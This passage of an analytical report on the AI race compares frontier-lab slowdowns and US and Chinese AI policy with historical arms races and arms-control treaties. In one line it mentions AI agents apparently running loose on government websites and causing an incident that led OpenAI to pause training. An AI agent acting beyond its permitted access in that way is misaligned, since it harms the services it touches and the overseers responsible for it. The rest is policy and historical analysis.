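The timing suggests that accidents slowed the labs more than their leaders' opinions did. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training before the September essays, and OpenAI stopped again after a second embarrassment. Employees may also have contributed to the pauses. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry attributed the pauses directly to the letter, but this is hard to check. OpenAI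 says it halted some work immediately after the incident, before the letter appeared. It would not say when the wider slowdown began, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Spending changed much less than training. Anthropic went ahead with its record share offering less than ten weeks after Amodei's essay. Three days after Musk endorsed the essay, Fortune reported that he was living in a trailer to oversee xAI's biggest expansion yet. Altman postponed OpenAI's share offering, and Berkowitz reports that he cited the amount of safety work to be done. But investors' reluctance explains the delay at least as well.

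### Conviction or commercial motive

Critics think the leaders' warnings serve their companies. Karpf argues that every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, which was already winning the race and had adopted the practices it wanted governments to require of every company. A slowdown that applies to all companies preserves the existing order, which benefits the company in the lead. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had doubted an earlier Anthropic proposal for the same reason. He told *Scientific American*, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he thought Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead".

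Alex Bores, the New York legislator, compared what companies say with what they pay lobbyists to do. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published a call for national safety requirements, including independent assessment, only days before Amodei's essay. The contrast is more damaging than speculation about motives, because OpenAI was opposing a form of the oversight it recommended in public. A company can honestly prefer one national rule to many state rules, but waiting for a national rule also postpones any rule until Congress acts.

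Some of the harshest criticism came from the companies' own employees. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him but stayed at the company. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believes Anthropic is trying its best but admits it has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. As with Rotblat and his colleagues, people can share an objection but disagree about whether leaving would help. Unlike Rotblat, Coxon could explain himself publicly, and his warning added to the momentum for regulation.

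Amodei replies that Anthropic has acted before anyone required it to. In his essay, he committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Amodei reported that the evaluators had started work by November. He also said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Altman accepts that safety measures slow progress and thinks they are worth it. He also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

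Karpf is skeptical of the evaluators. The law forces banks to have supervisors on the premises, but Anthropic can send its evaluators away. He argues that if Anthropic's funders pay the evaluators well, they lose their independence, and if they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. The objection is strong while the scheme is voluntary, but Amodei wants governments to make it compulsory and included this in his November proposals for legislation.

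What a company gives up is easier to observe than its leaders' motives. David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements would prove to be a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies. OpenAI began its second pause thirteen days later, though no law required it. A plausible cynical explanation is that stopping was good business, because agents loose on government websites had exposed the company to the risk of lawsuits and tougher rules. The pauses therefore don't settle whether conviction motivated them. A slowdown that hurt a lab's business in a month without an accident would be much better evidence of conviction, but no lab has done this yet.

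### How much time a leader can buy

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about six weeks in total, and some work continued during both. Six weeks is between 6% and 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger.

Permanent precautions may delay AI development more than pauses do. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. If its supply of computing power is fixed, OpenAI can do about 83% (1 / 1.2) as much of that work. Over a year, this would delay its research by two months at most, since some research does not need monitoring and OpenAI can buy more chips. Leaders can adopt such precautions without announcing a slowdown, which probably makes them easier to sustain.

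Amodei also wrote in September that American companies, even acting together, cannot slow down by more than their lead over China without letting unrestrained Chinese projects overtake them. One recent estimate of the lead was up to nine months. By his reasoning, even if people who agree with him led every American AI company, the companies could not provide the year or two he wants unless China slowed down as well.

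This limit assumes that leaders are willing to use the freedom they have, and those with the most formal control have not been the most cautious. Musk and Zuckerberg can overrule their shareholders, so neither can blame investors for the pace of his company. Altman has much less formal power. A leader's freedom depends on what the staff will accept, and that changed in less than three years. In 2023 OpenAI's staff showed that they could decide who ran the company, and by 2026 many staff at the labs wanted a way to slow down. When Altman paused training, his chief scientist was on record in favour of pacing, which was support that Shear never had.

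## Does the rival's conduct or pressure at home set the pace?

Treasury Secretary Bessent implied that China's conduct sets the American pace when he said the United States could not pause because China would not. If he is right, American companies and officials should speed up when China does and relax when it falls behind. If profits, careers and ambitions at home set the pace, those companies and officials should carry on much as before whatever China does. Scholars of arms races have tried to separate these two influences for a century, and many start from an equation with a separate term for each.

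### Richardson's equation

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also worked on the mathematics of weather forecasting, began to describe the causes of war in equations while he was serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews what later scholars made of his work. In the model, one country's arms (*x*) change over time (*t*) at the rate

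d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

and the arms of its rival (*y*) follow a matching equation. The term *ky* is the reaction to the rival, so *k* measures how strongly the country responds. The term *ax* is the drag of cost, which grows with the arsenal. The last term, *g*, is whatever motive would remain if the rival had no arms at all. Richardson called it grievance, but it can equally stand for a shipbuilders' lobby or an admiral's ambition.

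Suppose two identical countries have an *a* of 0.5, a *k* of 0.3 and a *g* of 2. Their arms stop changing when reaction and motive together equal the drag of cost:

0.3*x* + 2 = 0.5*x*, so *x* = 2 / (0.5 − 0.3) = 10

If neither country reacted to the other, each would settle at 2 / 0.5 = 4. Reaction therefore adds 6 of the 10 units, but only by multiplying a motive that comes from elsewhere. If *g* were 0, both countries would eventually disarm.

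If *k* is larger than *a*, neither country's arms level off. With a *k* of 0.6, two countries with 10 units each add 3 units a year, and at 20 units each they add 4 a year. The growth continues until something outside the equation stops it, such as war, bankruptcy or a change of policy. Richardson said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

A domestic change in one country can affect both countries' arsenals. If the first country in the original example loses its own motive while its rival keeps a *g* of 2, the first country's arsenal settles at 3.75 and the rival's at 6.25. On these figures, defeating the arms lobby in one country would shrink the other's arsenal by more than a third.

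Very different causes can produce the same arsenals. A country that ignores its rival completely but has a *g* of 5 also settles at 10. An observer could tell it apart from the country in the first example only if the rival disarmed. The country that reacts to its rival would then fall to 4, while the other would stay at 10. Bessent's argument assumes that the United States resembles the country that reacts.

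Two countries' spending can also rise together without either reacting to the other, if *g* grows in both at the same time. Smith adds that both may be responding to a third country. In AI, better chips and the success of ChatGPT gave American and Chinese companies reasons to spend more at the same time, and neither reason depends on a rival abroad.

Roughly, *k* represents the system-level explanation, and *g* represents the explanations based on leaders and domestic structures. The division is inexact, because a lobbyist who exaggerates a rival's strength makes the country react to arms that do not exist.

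### What statistical tests have found

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as the model predicts when *k* is large, but it would also have grown that way if each country's arms industry had simply pushed for more every year.

Later researchers used a stricter test, asking whether one country's past spending helps predict its rival's spending after allowing for the rival's own past spending. In *Arms Race Modeling*, Majeski and Jones (1981) applied this test to twelve pairs of countries commonly described as arms racers and found that in most pairs, the two countries' spending was independent. Where countries did respond to each other, Richardson's equation still did not fit. Smith concludes that there is little evidence of stable reactions between particular rivals. India and Pakistan looked like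 an exception between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

Comparisons across many countries find a larger effect. Collier and Hoeffler, in *Military expenditure*, studied spending worldwide from 1960 to 1999 and found that neighbours' budgets strongly influence a country's own. They estimate that an initial increase by one country eventually more than doubles, both in that country and in its neighbours. Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett, in *The Effects of the Security Environment on Military Expenditures*, studied 165 countries from 1950 to 2000. They found that when a country's risk of a fatal dispute was one percentage point higher, its military spending was about 3% higher.

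These results are compatible with the weaker results for particular pairs of countries. Countries in dangerous regions may spend more over the long run, while domestic politics determines how much they add in a given year. If AI works similarly, rivalry with China could explain why the US government cares about the technology, but not why a company releases a model in September rather than December.

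None of this evidence is very firm. Smith warns that researchers choose the measure of arms, the period and the form of the equation, and can keep trying combinations until one confirms what they already believed. Historical documents allow a different kind of test, because they sometimes record what people were reacting to.

### The naval race before 1914

The battleship race between Germany and Britain is the best-known example of action and reaction, but for most of its first decade only Germany was racing. Its navy laws of 1898 and 1900 began a fleet that would eventually be two-thirds as strong as Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office from 1897 to 1916, wanted a navy large enough to make an opponent afraid of engaging it (*The “Risk Fleet”*, 1900, German History in Documents and Images). He thought it would force Britain to treat Germany as an equal.

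Britain already had a rule that its fleet should be as large as the next two largest combined. But according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), British planners worried mainly about France and Russia until well after 1906. Tirpitz recalled in his memoirs, excerpted in *England and the German Fleet* (1920), that the British did not take his programme seriously at first.

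Britain took German shipbuilding seriously after 1908, when a new German law raised the rate to four large ships a year for four years. After a public panic in 1909, the British government ordered eight in a single year and raised taxes to help pay for them. Germany had copied Britain's new type of battleship, the *Dreadnought*, in 1906, but it did not match the British orders of 1909. The 1908 law reduced the German rate to two ships a year from 1912, and an amendment in 1912 added only three ships. So Britain reacted strongly once it felt threatened, while Germany mostly kept to a timetable that its parliament had already passed.

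Tirpitz's private reason for building the fleet was British power. He complained in a letter of February 1896, published as *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations*, that Germany was suffering for its weakness at sea in a dispute with Britain over the Transvaal, a republic in southern Africa. But Britain had dominated the seas for most of a century, so its dominance cannot explain by itself why Germany started building in 1898. By then, German trade had grown and Tirpitz had gained the support of an emperor who loved ships. Tirpitz also saw how a foreign setback could help him at home. He wrote in the same letter that an even larger disgrace would be useful if it opened the eyes of Germany's "misguided parliamentarians".

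The historian Eckart Kehr argued in 1930 that the fleet came out of a bargain in which industrialists got battleships and landowners got grain tariffs. Snyder later used this bargain in his general theory. In 1971, Volker Berghahn went further, arguing that Germany's old elites wanted the fleet to protect their position against parliament and the socialists. This became the dominant view. A passage from 1983, reprinted as *David Kaiser on the role of anti-socialist sentiment*, reports a "far-reaching consensus" that German foreign policy after 1897 was a response to socialism and democracy at home.

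The Norwegian historian Rolf Hobson disagrees. According to a review of his book in Connections, a history journal, he found that Tirpitz seldom used the argument about domestic politics, and then mainly to win support for the fleet. Hobson attributes the fleet to the professional interests of naval officers and the ideas of Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American writer on sea power. Mahan's ideas were just as popular in the United States, which expanded its navy in the same years although it had no Prussian aristocracy to protect. This comparison works as a substitution test and counts against Berghahn. It doesn't show that Germany was responding to a British threat, because naval officers' desire for a bigger navy is also a domestic cause.

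The naval office paid attention to opinion at home. A September 1900 report, *The German Naval Office and Public Opinion*, noted that opposition to the fleet had fallen in commercial and industrial circles but had risen among farmers. This fits Kehr's account of the industrialists quite well, but it also suggests that the other half of his bargain was unpopular with the farmers who were supposed to benefit from it.

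Domestic politics also helps to explain why Germany lost the naval race. In *The Goals of the German Battle Fleet* (1911), Vice Admiral Eduard von Capelle predicted that Britain would be less able than Germany to sustain an arms race. He was wrong, because the British government could raise new taxes much more easily. *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war* argues that Germany was rich enough to spend more on defence but that its system of public finance prevented it. In Richardson's terms, domestic politics affected how much cost slowed the build-up, as well as the motive for it. By 1914 Britain had 45 modern capital ships in service or under construction and Germany had 26, four fewer than Tirpitz's ratio required.

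### The missile gap

American fear of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s shows that a country can react to weapons its rival does not have. In 1959, the US intelligence agencies jointly projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961, according to a declassified history published by the US Department of Defense. The Air Force's intelligence chief predicted 185, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare. By April 1960, a working group had found only one operational launch site. The official figure fell sharply in September 1961, when new information led to the estimate in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). A 1963 estimate published by the Office of the Historian records that the Soviet Union had deployed its first type of intercontinental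 missile on only four launchers.

| Source of the figure | Soviet intercontinental missile launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Joint intelligence estimate, 1959 | 140–200 |
| Air Force intelligence, November 1959 | 185 |
| Joint intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| First type of missile, as deployed | 4 |

The joint estimate of 1959 was therefore 35 to 50 times too high. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a talking paper, maintains that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It blames the Soviet rocket tests and space flights from the summer of 1957 onward, which impressed everyone from analysts to the public. The agency had an interest in spreading the blame, though the Soviet successes were real and Khrushchev did exaggerate them. But British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence and produced more accurate figures for these missiles.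 That suggests the error had more to do with American assumptions than with Soviet secrecy, though the British did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

The mistake benefited the Air Force, which could ask for more missiles, and its suppliers, which could build them. It also helped John F. Kennedy, who made the supposed missile gap a theme of his presidential campaign and accused the Eisenhower administration of neglecting defence. People who benefit from a high estimate have little reason to look for errors in it, though none of this proves that anyone invented the figures.

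The United States still built more than 1,000 missiles after the error was corrected, which is more revealing than the error itself. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam recounts a conversation between Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. White House staff thought that 450 missiles would serve as well as the 950 McNamara was requesting. McNamara agreed but said 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". If the story is accurate, pressure at home accounted for more than half of the request.

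By the end of the 1960s, the Soviet Union also had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. American fear of a Soviet lead had helped produce a large American lead, which gave Soviet leaders a good reason to catch up. The race had begun partly because of that mistaken fear, but once the Soviet Union was trying to catch up, correcting the mistake could no longer stop it.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

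China's public plans for AI give little sign of a race to superintelligence. The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025, is the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, but Liu points out in Transformer that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through the economy, chiefly to raise growth and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Liu adds that the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI", and that China's top economic planning body has compared the technology to steam engines and electricity. Beijing also hasn't brought the country's computing power under central control, which a government would probably have to do to build superintelligence itself.

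China's public plans are weak evidence about any secret ones, since the United States did not announce the Manhattan Project either. The lack of central control over China's computing power is better evidence, because a project on that scale would be hard to hide. But a country can race without such a project. Washington has not pooled American computing power either, and the race there is among companies. It is therefore fairer to compare American companies with Chinese ones.

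Several heads of Chinese labs talk about AGI much as their American counterparts do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company was aiming for it. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further, describing AGI as a step towards superintelligence. Chinese scientists are more divided about how to reach it. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. If their view prevailed, China would invest more in robots and less in the huge data centres that worry Washington.

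Chinese companies also have far less to spend. Liu compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu AI has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest about $53 billion in AI and cloud computing over three years, while Meta's capital spending was about $72 billion in 2025 alone. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15%. That estimate was based on a sample of the world's capacity, but the gap is too wide for sampling to explain.

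Low spending can reflect modest aims or a lack of means. Liang said in the same interview that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which suggests that DeepSeek lacked the means. A better measure of how hard a lab is racing would be the share of its chips it uses to train more capable models instead of serving customers, because a lab with few chips can still devote most of them to training.

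The latest Chinese models suggest that some companies are trying hard to compete at the frontier. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and soon made its weights public, so anyone can download and run it. Sebastian Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that by early December it led all open-weight models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. In November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals the best American models, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba did not release the weights, which makes it look more like a competitor at the frontier than a supplier of cheap tools for factories.

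Moonshot also gave up some capability on purpose. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. A company that thought only about beating its rivals would not have made that sacrifice. But few customers pay for hacking skills, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so Moonshot had its own good reasons to be careful. Like most American safety measures, the change limited what people could do with the model and did not slow the development of the next one.

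*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The paper does cite a 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, takes the opposite view and calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for both countries, because superior models, computing power and talent will help decide which of them dominates the world. But he observes that open models consistently catch up with the best ones within months. If that continues, being first matters much less than his comparison implies.

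The evidence is consistent with China's leading companies wanting to build superintelligence while its government mainly wants economic growth. This is only partly reassuring, because a plan to spread AI through industry pays for many of the chips, power stations and engineers that building superintelligence would also require. But the government's focus on growth does make China a weaker explanation for the American pace. In Richardson's example, if the first country reacts to its rival and the rival does not react, the rival stays at 4 and the first settles at 6.4 instead of 10. Biologists have a reason to expect such uneven reactions, which Smith cites as the "life-dinner principle". The rabbit runs faster than the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. American officials often describe AI as a matter of national survival, while Chinese planners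 mostly describe it as a way to raise productivity.

### Does American policy fit a race?

If a government were racing China to build superintelligence, it would keep the best chips away from China, hire people who understand AI and perhaps start a national project. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Neither Biden nor Trump adopted it. The White House compared Trump's Genesis Mission of November 2025 to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to apply AI to scientific research.

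Biden's chip controls are what one would expect in such a race. Liu quotes Axios reporters who spoke to Biden's senior officials and concluded in January 2025 that the administration's moves were all "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

Trump's policies fit less well. In December 2025, he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes such decisions as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced either. The paper also notes that in early 2025 the administration's cost-cutting office targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, which meant losing most of those who worked on AI. A government that believed its survival depended on AI would not have done this.

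Trump's advisers would reply that they are in a different race, to spread American technology. Sriram Krishnan, one of his advisers on AI, dismissed the idea that AGI is imminent as a harmful distraction, "effectively proven wrong" by events. If nobody is close to AGI, selling chips to China does not hand over the decisive technology. David Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and by that definition every chip sold in China helps the United States win.

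This position is coherent, but it weakens the claim that China sets the pace of American policy. In Richardson's equation, a rival's strength pushes a country in only one direction, but American chip policy reversed from one president to the next.

### What export controls changed

Several writers fear that American export controls have pushed China into racing. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which harsher American measures drive China to look for leverage over the United States, possibly even in the Taiwan Strait. This could explain China's aims only if they changed after the controls began in October 2022.

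Most of China's goals for AI and chips predate 2022, but its effort to reach them has grown since then. China set up a national fund to build a chip industry in 2014 and announced its goal of leading the world in AI in 2017. In 2024, the fund's third round raised about $47 billion, as much as the first two together. In April 2025, Xi told China's Politburo that the country had to become self-reliant in AI, including in advanced chips.

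It is hard to tell how much of this effort the controls caused, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the controls began. A Chinese official or investor who became more interested in AI in 2023 could have been reacting to either event. Governments and companies in countries that faced no American controls also invested heavily after ChatGPT, so some of the Chinese increase would probably have happened without the controls.

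The controls had a clearer effect on methods. DeepSeek trained the model behind its breakthrough on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first controls, and its engineers worked hard to get more out of them. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. They do have a strong industrial base that produces plenty of data. If she is right, the controls helped to produce the modest Chinese strategy that opponents of the race narrative cite as evidence that nobody needed to fear China. China might follow the American approach more closely if it had unlimited chips.

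In the summer of 2025, the United States relaxed its export controls and agreed to resume sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. But Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would have taken every chip it could get. China's leaders seem to have cared more about building up their own suppliers, which makes sense if they expected the contest to last for decades. This is some of the best evidence that the Chinese state was not rushing to build superintelligence in 2025, though it doesn't show what Chinese leaders believe after the rapid progress of 2026.

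### Whose releases do the labs watch?

If labs race mainly against companies in their own country, the timing of their releases should show it, and some well-known coincidences suggest that it does. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and the first Claude on the same day in March 2023. In May 2024, OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual conference.

Coincidences in timing alone prove little, because labs release so many products. Suppose two labs each announce ten notable products a year, on random dates among 250 working days. They will share a date 0.4 times a year on average (10 × 10 / 250). Three labs form three pairs, so chance alone would produce a shared date more than once a year on average. International coincidences happen too. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, OpenAI announced that it had resumed frontier training, but the timing was due to OpenAI finishing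 its security overhaul.

Evidence about motives is more useful, and it mostly points to domestic rivals. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff and postponed other projects to improve ChatGPT. The company released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than two weeks after the memo. It must have been training the model for months by then, so Google's success can have affected only the last stage of development.

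The clearest case of pressure from a foreign rival is DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025. A week later, Altman called the new competitor invigorating and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". But OpenAI's next model, o3-mini, came out on 31 January, and Altman had already said on 17 January that it was about two weeks away. DeepSeek had more influence on what OpenAI gave away than on when it released models. OpenAI let free users try a reasoning model for the first time, and that August it published its first open-weight language models since 2019.

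Chinese labs watch one another as well. Alibaba released a model on the first day of the Lunar New Year in 2025, when most of China was on holiday, and advertised it as better than DeepSeek's. Alibaba had no reason to give up the holiday for an American rival, since its most important customers were in China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT.

These cases are too few to measure how strongly labs react to each other, and companies rarely publish the memos that would show this. A better test would be to see what other labs do when a rival stops, which is also how to tell Richardson's two countries apart. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came closest to this, but the longer one lasted only four weeks, and a lab months into training its next model has little reason to change its plans for such a short pause.

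## Can rivals restrain one another without a higher authority?

OpenAI's pauses were one company's decisions, so they do not show whether rivals could agree to slow down together. Under the strongest version of the system-level explanation, rival states could not, because no authority would enforce their agreement. But states have agreed to limit battleships, biological weapons and missiles without such an authority. If anarchy compels states to race, those agreements should have failed because states cheated or feared that others would.

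### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were each building or planning fleets they could hardly afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by listing the ships he wanted all three to scrap, including 30 American ones. The treaty the three countries signed with France and Italy in February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five countries also stopped building new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

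Japan accepted 60% of the American tonnage partly because the United States and Britain promised not to add fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Without strong bases nearby, the larger American fleet would have struggled to fight in Japanese waters. American codebreakers were also reading Tokyo's telegrams, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for 60% while its delegates were still demanding 70%. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but a battleship took about three years to build in shipyards that were hard to hide.

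The limits on battleships held for almost 15 years. Competition moved to cruisers, because the treaty restricted their size but not their number, and the signatories were soon building them to the largest permitted size. A conference in Geneva failed to settle the numbers in 1927, but one in London succeeded in 1930. Japanese nationalists hated the result, and one of them shot the prime minister who had accepted it. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

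Some Japanese cruisers had secretly exceeded the size limit, but cheating did not end the treaty. Japan left openly, giving the two years' notice the treaty required, after officers who had never accepted the ratio gained more control over policy. The international system was as anarchic in 1922 as in 1934, so Japanese politics explain the collapse better than anarchy does.

### Germs

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of breaking the treaty could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union could each veto any action.

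The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, when President Nixon decided they added little to its nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but did not learn the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

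This case fits the system-level explanation best. Vaccine factories and weapons factories use similar fermenters, so analysts could not tell them apart in satellite images. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Yet the United States did not resume its programme after Sverdlovsk, although it had better grounds for suspicion than he did. Its leaders did not want the weapons, so a rival's cheating gave them little reason to race.

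### Missiles and missile defences

The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 on land for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each country defend only two sites against missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. The countries reduced this to one site each in 1974. Both used satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

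The freeze covered launchers but not warheads, and, as with cruisers, the competition moved to what the negotiators had left out. The United States had already begun to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. The Soviet Union followed, and each country added thousands of warheads without breaking the agreement.

The ABM Treaty did better, probably because the two governments had come to agree that missile defences were dangerous. In 1967 American officials argued that defences would only provoke the other side into building more missiles, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, angrily replied that defence was moral. Five years later his government signed the treaty, which rested on the American argument. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty. Soviet officials denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and dismantled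 the radar. The United States left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, not because of Russian cheating.

Inspectors played a much larger part in the INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors counted missiles at declared bases, watched their destruction and could return at short notice. They also kept a permanent watch outside one missile factory in each country for 13 years. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked like one from a banned missile, so American inspectors used an X-ray machine to check what was leaving.

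Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to the United States, Russia began testing a forbidden cruise missile several years later. The United States made the accusation public in 2014, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had built many missiles of the banned type since 1987.

### Which conditions mattered

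| Agreement | How rivals checked | Terms | Shared view of the danger | Support at home | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Ships were hard to hide | Unequal | Mostly about cost | Strong at first, later lost in Japan | Held for almost 15 years; cruiser race |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No inspections | Equal ban | No | Strong in the US; Soviet military wanted the weapons | Secret Soviet programme |
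| SALT I Interim Agreement | Satellites | Unequal numbers of launchers | Partial | Senators demanded equality next time | Freeze held; warheads multiplied |
| ABM Treaty | Satellites | Equal | Yes, by 1972 | Senate approved it 88–2 | Lasted 30 years |
| INF Treaty | Inspectors on site until 2001 | Equal, at zero | Yes, in 1987 | Senate approved it 93–5 | Missiles destroyed; collapsed in 2019 |

The clearest difference between the Biological Weapons Convention and the other agreements is verification. Verification did not always require inspectors, because battleships and missile silos are large and slow to build, which makes them hard to hide. Equal terms helped agreements last, whereas the unequal naval ratio gave Japanese officers a grievance for as long as it existed. Domestic support determined when several of the agreements ended. These famous treaties are too few to establish how much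 each condition contributed, especially because the conditions often occurred together.

In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argued that arms control fails when countries need it and succeeds only when they don't, because rivals hostile enough to need it cannot agree. Yet hostile rivals have signed arms control agreements. Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and Ronald Reagan signed the INF Treaty while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. But Gray has a point, in that states are more willing to give up weapons that are of little use to them. The United States closed its one missile defence site in 1976, only months after finishing it, because the site offered so little protection. Governments expect far more from advanced AI, so they would give up more by limiting it.

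The treaties refute the claim that anarchy makes restraint impossible, but not the weaker claim that states without a common authority reliably limit only what they can monitor, and then compete in other areas.

### Why no lab wants to slow down alone

Unlike the two superpowers, American AI companies have an authority above them, so they should find it easier to restrain one another. In practice they have mostly asked that authority for help. *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter of 28 July 2026, called on the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible. More than 1,200 employees of the leading labs had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories said their companies face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

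Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that one of the signatories, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared a coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. In its own statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company placed the need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Pacing was easy to support on those terms, since they committed OpenAI to nothing that summer.

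Anthropic's research institute wrote in June that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. The stock market adds to the pressure against slowing down. Martin notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI shares fell in the days after Amodei and his rivals called for a slowdown in September.

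Anthropic also said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. If it meant this, it faces a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because it would prefer joint restraint to racing ahead while others hold back. But its conditions would be hard to meet. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop, each would need proof that the others had stopped, and somebody would have to decide when the pause began and ended.

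### How companies have kept voluntary promises

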